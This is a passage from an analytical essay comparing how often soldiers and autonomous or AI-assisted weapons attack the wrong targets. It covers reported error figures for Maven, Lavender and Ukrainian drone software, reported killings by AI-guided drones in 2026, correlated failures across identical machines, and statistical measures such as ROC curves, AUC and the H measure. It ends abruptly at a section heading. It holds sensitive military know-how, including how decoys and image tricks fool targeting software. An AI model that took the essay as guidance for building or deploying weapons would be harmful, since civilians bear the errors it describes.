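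Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. But he opposes letting a machine decide, at least in close ground combat, because he thinks a machine can calculate but cannot judge what a person intends. He is more open to autonomous weapons in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean, although the Patriot shootdowns happened in the air. His case shows how hard the job is for an experienced leader with good support, but not whether a machine would have done it better.

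Human and machine error can also be hard to separate. During the first phase of the 2026 war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. American forces were using Palantir's Maven targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. If old intelligence was the main cause, the attack resembles the embassy bombing. If people trusted a faulty recommendation, software contributed to what would otherwise count as human error. A baseline drawn from recent wars will include some mistakes with both human and software causes.

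### Human weakness and human restraint

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and thinks calmly. He draws on decades of psychology research to argue that real soldiers are less reliable. People holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In an experiment, Patriot missile operators gave too much weight to misleading early information, even when better information followed. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, the military expected an attack from a particular make and model of car. Operators watching a car that matched discounted signs that it was the wrong one.

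Fatigue worsens targeting decisions. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers firing live rifles at pop-up silhouettes made worse decisions about when to fire after 49 minutes of a demanding attention task than after 49 minutes of a documentary about trains. Heller also cites a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% of whom were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants.

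Heller's evidence strongly challenges the idea that humans are dependable, but some of it is further from combat than he suggests. He describes the participants in the 2002 video-game experiments as police officers who more readily shot Black men, but they were students and other members of the public. When Correll and colleagues tested both officers and civilians, the civilians again needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one, while the officers showed no clear difference. The officers were still slower to respond correctly to unarmed Black men and armed white men. Training had apparently not removed the stereotype, but it may have kept it from affecting their decisions to shoot.

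Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers. Human failings alone cannot establish this. They make the soldiers' record easier to beat, but someone still has to measure how the weapons perform, and a machine that does not tire can keep repeating the same mistake.

People also refuse, hesitate and correct themselves. The Norwegian result means that about four in ten exhausted cadets were not willing to follow the order. Some guided weapons send back pictures until impact, so a pilot who notices that the target is wrong can have a few seconds to steer the weapon away. Hesitation is a disadvantage when the target is a real fighter, and engineers can also design a machine to abort an attack. Nobody knows how often soldiers save civilians in these ways, because attacks that don't happen are seldom investigated.

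Some soldiers may also protect civilians by refusing an order to kill them, which error rates do not measure. A machine given the same order could identify every civilian correctly and attack them all.

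## How often do machines attack the wrong target, and do they fail differently?

No army appears to have published figures on how often a weapon that selects its own targets attacks the wrong one. The available figures mostly describe related systems, such as software that spots vehicles in drone video, steers a drone into a target its pilot has chosen, or lists suspected militants for officers to approve. The table shows the main figures, newest first.

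| System | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian software for drone video, 2026 | Detects 70% of enemy targets | Hit rate, for detection only |
| Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation, 2025 | 70–80% of strikes succeed | Success in reaching a target, not in choosing one |
| Zvook, Ukrainian microphones that listen for drones and missiles, 2025 | 1.6% false positives | False-alarm rate or share of wrong alerts (unclear which) |
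| Maven, American targeting software, 2024 | Identifies about 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts | Plain accuracy or hit rate (unclear which) |
| Lavender, Israeli software, 2023 | About 10% of the people it selects are wrong | Share of wrong nominations |
| Maven, early use in Somalia | More than half of detections are wrong | Share of wrong detections |

### Results from Ukraine

The newest figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, released in August 2026. The ministry's software processes more than 100,000 streams of drone video a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry trained it on a collection that now holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames of infantry, tanks and artillery.

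The 70% means little without a false-alarm rate, which the ministry does not give. That rate matters more as people become less involved in the decision. The ministry says one use for models built on this data is in a drone that enters an area, detects a target on its own and acts according to its mission.

The ministry also reported 70% in 2025, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, but that figure was for vehicles and equipment. If the newer figure includes soldiers on foot, who are harder to spot than tanks, the software has improved even though the number hasn't changed. The ministry does not break the figure down by type of target.

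Autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS. Without it, even highly skilled pilots usually manage only 30–50%. But the pilot still picks the target, and the software takes over for the final approach, when jamming often cuts the radio link. If the pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone hits the bus, the navigation has still worked. The figures are good evidence that machines steer better than people under jamming, but not that they choose targets better.

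CSIS also describes ZIR, a kit that lets a drone detect targets and lock on to them from a kilometre away. It can tell infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars apart. That is useful, but a vehicle's type does not determine whether it is a lawful target. CSIS gives no error rates for the kit.

The 1.6% for Zvook could be the share of harmless sounds that trigger an alert or the share of alerts that are false. Either way, telling a cruise missile from a tractor by sound is easier than the task of a weapon that attacks people, which may have to tell fighters from farmers who look just like them.

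### Maven and Lavender

The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Special operators in Somalia found the first version so useless that they disconnected it. They later got some value from it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. As with SKYNET's flags, the share of wrong detections depends partly on how rare real targets were in the footage.

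*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises reporting by Bloomberg that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between people and military software in the public record, and the people did clearly better. But the summary gives no false-alarm rate for the analysts or the software, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from it. The result is also a poor guide to current software, because computer vision has improved a great deal since the tests.

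Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants, nominated individuals instead of objects as targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases, and that one source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male (quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza*, 2024).

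Intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, according to the magazine's text as reproduced by iSideWith. The 10% is therefore the share of the people checked who were wrongly selected. ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) gives the number of people marked as 37,000, so about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked if the sample was representative. Gaza had roughly two million civilians, so the chance that Lavender wrongly marked any one of them would be about 0.2%. Both rates describe the same list, so someone defending the system could quote the lower one and a critic the higher.

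Even the 10% error rate leaves out much of the harm. Affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and the sources said Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. The army often bombed targets in their homes, and the relatives who died with them do not count as errors in the sample.

The Israeli army disputes the account of how it used Lavender, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key targeting decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. On either account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each attack.

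### The first reported killings by AI-guided weapons

Landmines have long killed people whom no one had chosen as targets. In 2026, there were reports that drones using AI to select their own targets had killed people.

The earlier event was a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they killed at least two soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an obvious interest in the technology's reputation. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

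Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the test is almost no evidence of whether the drones could tell lawful targets from protected people. Whoever launched them presumably expected only enemy soldiers there, so close to 100% of the people in the area were lawful targets and an attack on almost anyone would have been correct. A wounded or surrendering soldier would have been an exception, and nothing in the account suggests that the drones could recognise one.

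The other event killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Russian operators sent a small drone towards a petrol station and left it to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that all three were running for shelter.

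Ukrainian officers and investigators provided the evidence that no person was steering. They said the drones in the attack sent no radio signals and had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained small commercial computers made by Nvidia. The Russians had not encrypted the one from the fatal strike, so investigators could read its maps and the code describing the drone's targets. Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs the newspaper took. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an article about the investigation, notes that the photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed the civilians. The evidence that Russia is testing such weapons is therefore strong, but the claim about this particular drone depends on Ukrainian officials' accounts.

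The three people died because the drone failed to get past a building in flight, not because it mistook them for propane tanks. A test of how well its software recognised tanks would not have revealed that weakness.

Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the petrol station had no military use, a drone that hit the tanks exactly as its designers intended would still have carried out a mistaken engagement. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

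### One fault in every copy

Two machines with the same software and the same sensor readings will normally make the same mistake, whereas one soldier may take a rake for a rifle when another would see a rake. Scharre warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type might do so at once.

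In September 2026 a defence source told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia over three months. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. A fault in the AI software could affect thousands of weapons before anyone noticed it.

An average error rate does not capture the risk of many machines failing at once. In a hypothetical example, an infantry force and a drone force each make 10,000 attacks a year, and each wrongly kills 100 people a year on average. Each infantry attack has an independent 1% chance of killing one person by mistake. The drones almost never make individual mistakes, but they share a fault that a rare combination of conditions triggers. Those conditions occur at random, once a year on average, and the fault kills 100 people each time.

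The infantry force wrongly kills between 80 and 120 people in about 95% of years. The drone force wrongly kills nobody in 37% of years, 100 people in another 37%, and 200 or more in the remaining 26%. An inspector who watched the drones for a year would therefore have a 37% chance of seeing no wrongful killings. 100 deaths in one day can also wipe out a village, overwhelm the only hospital, or provoke a wider war if the dead belong to a country that was not fighting.

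Statisticians describe the difference with a correlation, written *ρ*, which measures how strongly an error in one attack goes together with an error in another. If *n* attacks each have a probability *p* of one wrongful death, and every pair of attacks has the same correlation, then:

- Standard deviation of total deaths = √( *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

With 10,000 attacks and a 1% error rate, the average is 100 deaths whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation is about 10 deaths if the errors are independent, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to about 100, the same as in the drone force. So even a weak tendency to fail together makes the total much less predictable.

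Lavender had this kind of fault without suddenly malfunctioning. An intelligence officer quoted by ScheerPost said that most of its mistakes happened because it identified suspects by their phones, so if a man had given his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, the army would bomb whoever now carried it. An officer who took 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male would not have caught this error.

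### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Software that learns from examples tends to do worse in conditions that differ from those examples. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A person who has seen only intact tanks would probably recognise a wrecked one. CSIS lists fog, rain and dense towns among the conditions that still make automatic recognition less reliable in Ukraine.

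People also see badly in fog, but Scharre argues that they can notice when something is odd and depart from their instructions, while a machine may fail badly in conditions its designers didn't plan for. He expects machines to outperform people in normal conditions but, in unexpected ones, to make mistakes that people would have avoided. If he is right, a machine's average error rate depends heavily on how many unexpected situations the test includes.

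Enemies can also create strange situations on purpose. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes research in which a paper label reading "iPod" led an object-recognition program to classify an apple as an iPod. Soldiers can be tricked too, which is why both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks. CSIS says AI software can spot some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also calls decoys one of the software's most pressing problems. Both can be true at different times because each side keeps adapting. But a trick that fools one copy of a program should fool every other copy until engineers retrain the program. An enemy who captures an unencrypted weapon, as Ukraine did, can also study how it identifies targets.

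Targeting software can make mistakes even without enemy interference or bad weather. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed a video of an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science reports that the algorithm also marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets. People tend to assume that anyone who can do the harder task can do the easier one. That is usually true of soldiers, but it's not a safe assumption about software.

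Such errors are dangerous partly because nobody is looking for them. A commander knows that tired troops misjudge distant figures at dusk, and can order them to wait for daylight. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the United Nations study on which the Popular Science article is based, worries about failure points that existing tests could not have anticipated. Soldiers can watch for a weapon confusing trees with people if they know it does so, but otherwise they may find out only after it has fired.

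### Do people and software fail on the same images?

Vision scientists have a way to measure whether two observers make the same mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong (*o*) with how often that would happen by chance if their errors were unrelated (*e*):

- *κ* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

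Suppose a person and a program each classify 90% of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of images and both are wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement, *e*, is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.5. A *κ* of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images, and a *κ* of 0 would mean their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

The researchers found that the errors made by people and by the neural networks of the time overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The networks made very similar errors to one another, even when their designs differed. For a 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues collected about 85,000 judgements from 90 people on unusual or distorted images. By then, the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the image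 sets, but they still made different errors. The overlap with people's errors often grew when networks were trained on much larger collections of images.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) checked how much of this could be statistical noise. Many of the reported differences between programs were too small to be reliable, but the general difference between people and programs remained.

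These experiments used pictures of everyday objects, so the size of the overlap could be quite different for a weapon that uses drone footage to judge whether people are fighters. The agreement among programs is still a warning for armies, because buying drones from two manufacturers may give little protection against a shared fault if both have trained similar software on similar images.

People and machines can work better together if they make few of the same mistakes. Suppose the invented human and machine from the earlier sections assess each contact separately, at their original settings, and attack only when both classify it as a lawful target. If their classifications are independent within each group of contacts, they attack 0.5% of protected contacts (5% of 10%) and 57% of lawful targets. If the machine also selects every protected contact the human would attack, the rate is 5%,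 the same as for the human alone. The calculation assumes that the person decides before seeing the machine's result, but the officers approving Lavender's nominations saw them first.

Maven offers a small example of how people and software that make different errors can catch what the other misses. Kraus recounts a live raid in which one of its algorithms, although the software was wrong more often than right, detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

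### Repairing machines, and the errors people share

A repeated fault is easier to find than unrelated mistakes, and engineers can correct it in every copy. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect recordings of it, and then updates all the sensors remotely. An army that wanted 10,000 soldiers to recognise something new would have to teach each of them.

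Fixing the drones' fault could reverse the comparison between the two invented forces. If engineers found and removed the fault after the drones had wrongly killed 100 people, and introduced no new one, the total would stay at 100. The infantry force would wrongly kill about 1,000 people over ten years unless its training improved. The case for machines is therefore stronger in a long war with honest investigations than in the first week of a short one.

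Investigators may lack the evidence to study a machine's error. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A loitering munition also destroys its own computer when it explodes. Even if engineers can reproduce a deep-learning system's mistake, they may not understand why it happens, and then they cannot be sure that retraining has removed the cause. If a weapon kills a farmer whom its software has mislabelled as a fighter, its records may show a success, as a soldier's would after the same mistake.

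Human errors are not independent either, so the infantry force in the example is idealised. Soldiers share training, prejudices and orders. If a headquarters wrongly declares a village empty of civilians, every unit that trusts the report will make the same mistake. The targeting data that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab was out of date for everyone who relied on it. Once officers had approval to adopt Lavender's lists, many of them used the same flawed method of identifying people. Nobody has measured how correlated errors are among soldiers or among autonomous weapons. The correlation is probably higher for identical machines, but the difference is one of degree.

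A member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that hit friendly forces in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's test results contradict the second claim. The claim about the 2011 shot may be right, but it can't be tested.

People can also spread a machine's error, and sometimes stop it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because they believed it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the false finding passed up the chain of command. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake.

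## Can a human and a machine be ranked when they make different errors?

Sometimes they can. If one shooter has a lower rate of either mistaken engagements or missed targets, and no higher rate of the other, it is the better shooter however anyone weighs the two errors. Statisticians call this dominance. If each shooter is better on one rate, ranking them requires knowing how many missed targets are as bad as one mistaken engagement and what share of the contacts are lawful targets (the base rate).

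The invented human and machine at their original settings are an example of the second kind. The human attacks 5% of protected contacts and finds 64% of lawful targets, while the machine attacks 10% and finds 89%.

### The same two shooters change places

A shooter's weighted error total is the number of missed targets plus *k* times the number of mistaken engagements, where *k* is the number of missed targets considered as bad as one mistaken engagement. The table shows how many of each error the two shooters make per 1,000 contacts and the value of *k* at which their totals are equal. The machine has the lower total when *k* is below that value, and the human does when *k* is above it.

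| Lawful targets among contacts | Human: missed / mistaken | Machine: missed / mistaken | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 / 25 | 55 / 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 36 / 45 | 11 / 90 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 3.6 / 49.5 | 1.1 / 99 | 0.05 |

Suppose a commander thinks that one mistaken engagement is as bad as two missed targets. If half the contacts are fighters, the human's weighted error total is 230 and the machine's is 155, so the commander should prefer the machine. If a tenth are fighters, the totals are 126 and 191, so the commander should prefer the human, even though neither shooter's error rates have changed.

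If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the mistaken-engagement rate and *p* the base rate, the break-even point is:

- Break-even *k* = [(*h* of machine − *h* of human) / (*f* of machine − *f* of human)] × *p*/(1 − *p*)

For these two shooters, the part in square brackets is 0.25/0.05, or 5, so someone with a cost ratio of 10 should choose the machine only where more than two thirds of contacts are fighters.

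On a graph of hit rates against mistaken-engagement rates, *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* draws straight lines joining points with the same expected cost. The base rate and the cost ratio determine the slope, and steeper lines favour the shooter with fewer mistaken engagements over the one with more hits.

People can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exactly how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Where a tenth of the contacts are fighters, someone who considers it twice as bad and someone who considers it 200 times as bad should both choose the human. They would disagree only if the break-even point fell between their two figures.

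### What a new threshold can fix

Engineers can rank the human and the machine in the running example without a cost ratio by raising the machine's threshold for attacking. At any threshold between 1.645 and 2.145, the machine has lower rates of both errors than the human had at the original setting. At 1.9, for example, it attacks 2.9% of protected contacts and finds 73% of lawful targets. Their abilities could be ranked, but the original comparison didn't show this because the machine was set to attack more readily than the human.

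A manufacturer could therefore say truthfully that its machine recognises fighters better than a soldier does, and still deliver a weapon that attacks twice as many civilians. An army that sets each shooter to minimise its total cost may also find that the machine attacks more civilians than the human, as in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10. A claim about a weapon has to refer to the setting that the army will use.

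A machine may have lower rates of both errors than a human, but those rates are averages over many encounters. Someone who fears a single massacre more than the same number of scattered deaths might still reject the machine if all its copies could fail at once.

### When the curves cross

Changing the threshold works in the running example because the machine's ROC curve, which shows every pair of rates it can reach, lies above the human's throughout. Real ROC curves may cross. Suppose a second machine gets some evidence of hostility from nearly every fighter but seldom conclusive evidence. In the model, its distribution for lawful targets is centred at 1.8 and is half as wide as its distribution for protected contacts. The human's two distributions are equally wide, with centres 2.0 apart.

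| Mistaken-engagement rate | Human's hit rate | Second machine's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 85% |
| 5% | 64% | 62% |
| 1% | 37% | 15% |

The second machine is better than the human at loose thresholds and much worse at strict ones. If half the contacts are fighters and the two errors are equally bad, the machine makes 107 errors per 1,000 contacts at its best threshold, and the human makes 159. If each mistaken engagement counts as ten missed targets, the lowest weighted total is 430 for the machine and 359 for the human. Even when each shooter uses its best threshold, the ranking depends on how much worse a mistaken engagement is than a missed target.

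Such curves probably cross often. The statistician David Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare versions with similar curves, and when two curves are similar, one is unlikely to lie wholly above the other. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared various classifiers on ten data sets. A single classifier was best throughout on only one of them. Those classifiers were not weapons, and a soldier's curve may differ from a machine's more than the curves of two versions of a program differ from each other. But testers have no reason to assume that the soldier's and machine's curves will not cross.

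### Why one number cannot settle it

Engineers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it (AUC). A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen lawful target gives stronger evidence of being a lawful target than a randomly chosen protected contact does. The invented human has an AUC of 0.92 and the original machine has 0.96.

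The area under the curve (AUC) is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, a base rate or a cost ratio, so two testers with the same data get the same answer. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it. It remains popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. The AUC was the most common measure at the health conference, while plain accuracy was most common at the other two.

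AUC has an obvious weakness when curves cross. The second machine has an AUC of 0.95, higher than the human's 0.92, but it finds far fewer fighters at the strict settings that an army ought to use around civilians.

Hand's main objection is that the AUC weights cost ratios differently for different detectors. For each ratio, a detector has a best threshold and a lowest achievable cost. A tester who does not know the right ratio can average those lowest costs over many ratios, giving more weight to the ratios that seem more likely. Hand proved that, if users always choose the best threshold, the AUC amounts to such an average, but its weights depend on how often the detector produces each strength of evidence.

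In the running example, with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, the AUC gives cost ratios above 10 about 23% of the weight when a tester scores the human and 32% when a tester scores the machine. How bad it is to kill a civilian should not depend on which shooter is being tested. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers without converting them.

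Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. Using it instead of AUC can reverse a ranking. On a small set of bank customers' records, one classifier had an AUC of 0.567 and another had a higher AUC of 0.591, but the first scored higher on the H measure, with 0.038 against 0.035. Both classifiers were poor and the gaps were small, so the example shows only that reversals happen.

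The standard weights Hand proposed in 2009 would suit weapons badly. They treat the two errors symmetrically, so half the weight goes to ratios at which missing a fighter is worse than killing a civilian. Only about 2% goes to ratios at which killing a civilian is more than ten times as bad as missing a fighter. Hand says researchers who know more about how bad each error is likely to be should use their own weights, and an army would have to choose its own.

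Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold. Real users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best in use. Flach and colleagues prove that if a user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen test case as the threshold, whatever the errors cost, the AUC measures expected cost with the same weights for every detector. They also show that Hand's measure is a variant of the older area under the cost curve, and they regard the standard weights in Hand's measure as at least as arbitrary as equal weights.

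The reply answers the mathematical objection, but it does not make the AUC a good measure for weapons. Applied to weapons, its interpretation of the AUC assumes an army that picks someone at random from the test and attacks everyone who looks more like a fighter than that person. If users choose thresholds this way, even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.25 by the paper's measure, compared with 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

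Hand and Anagnostopoulos also accept the AUC for screening with a fixed quota. If a clinic can examine only 100 patients, it should take the 100 with the highest scores, so the threshold has to vary between detectors. Even then, using the AUC means treating every possible quota as equally likely, which they think is seldom right. A swarm of 20 drones ordered to attack the 20 likeliest targets would have a quota, but the order would be reckless because the drones would attack 20 people even in a village with no fighters.

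Flores and colleagues offer a more useful method for weapons. They consider how many times as bad one kind of error is as the other, and average the harm from a detector's errors over only the range of values that people find plausible. An army could publish its range, say from 5 to 100, and critics could repeat the calculation with another. The method still requires a moral judgement, but it lets everyone see how much the result depends on it. If either the human or the machine is better across the whole range, they can be ranked without the average.

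### Who bears the errors

Even a machine with lower rates of both kinds of error will attack some people the human would have spared. Suppose the original machine, at its strict setting, and the human each assess the same 1,000 civilians, and their errors are unrelated. The human attacks 50 of them and the machine attacks 16, about 15 of whom the human would have spared. If nobody can tell in advance who those 15 will be, every civilian still has a reason to prefer the machine, because it lowers each civilian's risk of being attacked.

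That reason doesn't apply to people who can tell they belong to a group the machine often misjudges. In the next invented example, a human and a third machine find the same share of fighters. They meet 900 unarmed civilians and 100 hunters carrying rifles.

| Group | Human attacks | Machine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 unarmed civilians | 36 (4%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 armed hunters | 14 (14%) | 21 (21%) |
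| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |

The machine attacks 20 fewer people in total, but it raises each hunter's risk by half. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should choose it. The hunters could reasonably object that they face more risk so that other people can be safer. In a place where hunters made up more than 30% of the civilians, the machine would attack more people than the human, with no change in how it treated either group.

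*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how a biased system could misjudge people. A system that learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy might mistake men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration for enemies. It might treat a disabled person's shouting or failure to respond as hostile. If developers trained it to recognise surrender only by raised arms, it could attack people whose culture uses another sign. The analysis draws partly on hypothetical cases that 15 experts discussed at a workshop, so these are possible faults, not measured error rates.

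The size of a vulnerable group can also change during a war. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities may rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. A machine that misjudges them would then have a higher average error rate at the end of the war than at the start.

Humans also misjudge some groups more often than others, as the 14% error rate for hunters shows, so a gap between groups is not by itself a reason to prefer the soldier. Separate error rates for each group can also help planners divide the work better. Suppose the third machine recognises rifles reliably and refers every armed person to the human. If the human's error rate stays the same, the two together attack 23 people, 9 unarmed civilians and 14 hunters. That is fewer than either would attack alone, and neither group is worse off than with the human alone.

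### Comparing people who use different weapons

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that a machine's reliability at a task is not directly comparable with a human's. The proper comparison, in Wood's view, is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons.

Wood compares autonomous weapons to rifles. How often a rifle jams depends on whether the soldier is in a temperate forest or a sandy desert, and on whether he keeps the sand out. A trained marine in a desert may get better results than a novice in a laboratory. An autonomous weapon's reliability likewise depends on the people who maintain it, know its limits and decide where to send it, so Wood thinks testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user.

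Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires a missile where both are present and it hits the civilian transmitter, Wood blames the commander, because the missile did what anyone familiar with it would expect.

A commander's choice of where to use a machine can affect the number of mistaken engagements more than the machine's error rate does. Suppose one commander sends the hypothetical machine at its original setting, with a 10% mistaken-engagement rate, to positions where it will meet 20 protected contacts. Another sends the same machine at its strict setting, with a 1.6% rate, into a town where it will meet 2,000. The first commander should expect 2 mistaken engagements and the second 32. A test of the machine alone would not measure this difference in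 the commanders' judgement.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) applies the idea to a hypothetical attack on an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger the office workers next door. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers inside but would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the commander expects it to target three to five civilians.

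The drone is a terrible detector, since it attacks roughly half the civilians it meets. The bomb involves no mistaken engagement in the usual sense, because the commander aims it at a lawful target, yet it kills more civilians. Wood is right that the drone is the less harmful choice, but a ranking by mistaken engagements would favor the bomb. The count also depends on what people treat as one attack. Wood treats the drone's whole mission as a single attack on the headquarters, whereas someone who counts each shot would record several attacks on civilians.

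But the example is easy because both weapons kill every soldier in the building, and everyone the drone would kill inside would also die in the bombing. The drone therefore ranks above the bomb however one weighs civilian deaths against missed soldiers. That reason has little to do with comparing people instead of machines.

Ranking becomes difficult again when there is a third option. Suppose a raid by soldiers would kill one civilian, but a third of the enemy officers would escape and four of the attackers would die. To choose between the raid and the drone, the commander has to decide whether letting fewer officers escape and losing fewer soldiers would justify the deaths of two to four more civilians. Wood's comparison covers the whole operation instead of the machine alone, but it still requires weighing different kinds of outcomes against each other. It also doesn't specify which alternative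 to compare the drone with, and a drone can easily do better than a bomb that kills everyone.

In some missions, the comparison Wood proposes includes the direct comparison of human and machine that he rejects. If a robot replaces a soldier with a rifle at a checkpoint, the main change is who or what judges whether each person is a fighter. Testers can show the soldier and the robot the same people under the same conditions and count how often each mistakes civilians for fighters and fighters for civilians. They should then add the effects of the crew and the commander, but they have no reason to leave out the direct comparison.

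### When "better than human" is a meaningful claim

An army could make a definite claim about the original invented machine. At daytime checkpoints in one region, a unit using it at a threshold of 1.9 attacks 2.9% of civilians and finds 73% of fighters, while a unit with rifles and its usual sights attacks 5% and finds 64%. Testers could show this to be false, which they could not do with the bare statement that the machine is better than a human. A claim of this kind has to meet several conditions:

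- It names the task, the surroundings and the people on both sides of the comparison, including their equipment and the commander's part in choosing where to fight.
- It gives both error rates at the threshold the army will use, since an accuracy figure or an AUC can favour a weapon that attacks more civilians.
- If each side is better on one rate, it states the cost ratios and base rates for which the ranking holds.
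- It gives separate results for groups and conditions in which the machine might do worse, and says who would face a higher risk.
- Where the two sides would make different numbers of attacks, or endanger bystanders to different degrees, it compares the total harm as well as the rates.

A ranking of human and machine that holds at a checkpoint may not hold in a night raid. It also lapses if engineers change the machine's threshold or retrain its software, because the published error rates were measured on the earlier version.

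## How much testing would show that a weapon beats a human?

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its weapon attacks 2.5% of protected contacts and that soldiers attack 5%. A trial with 40 civilians could not support this claim. On average, the soldiers would attack two of them and the machine would attack one, and luck alone often produces a gap of that size. The number of contacts a trial needs depends mainly on how rare the mistakes are and how large an improvement the army wants to prove.

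### Trials with no mistakes

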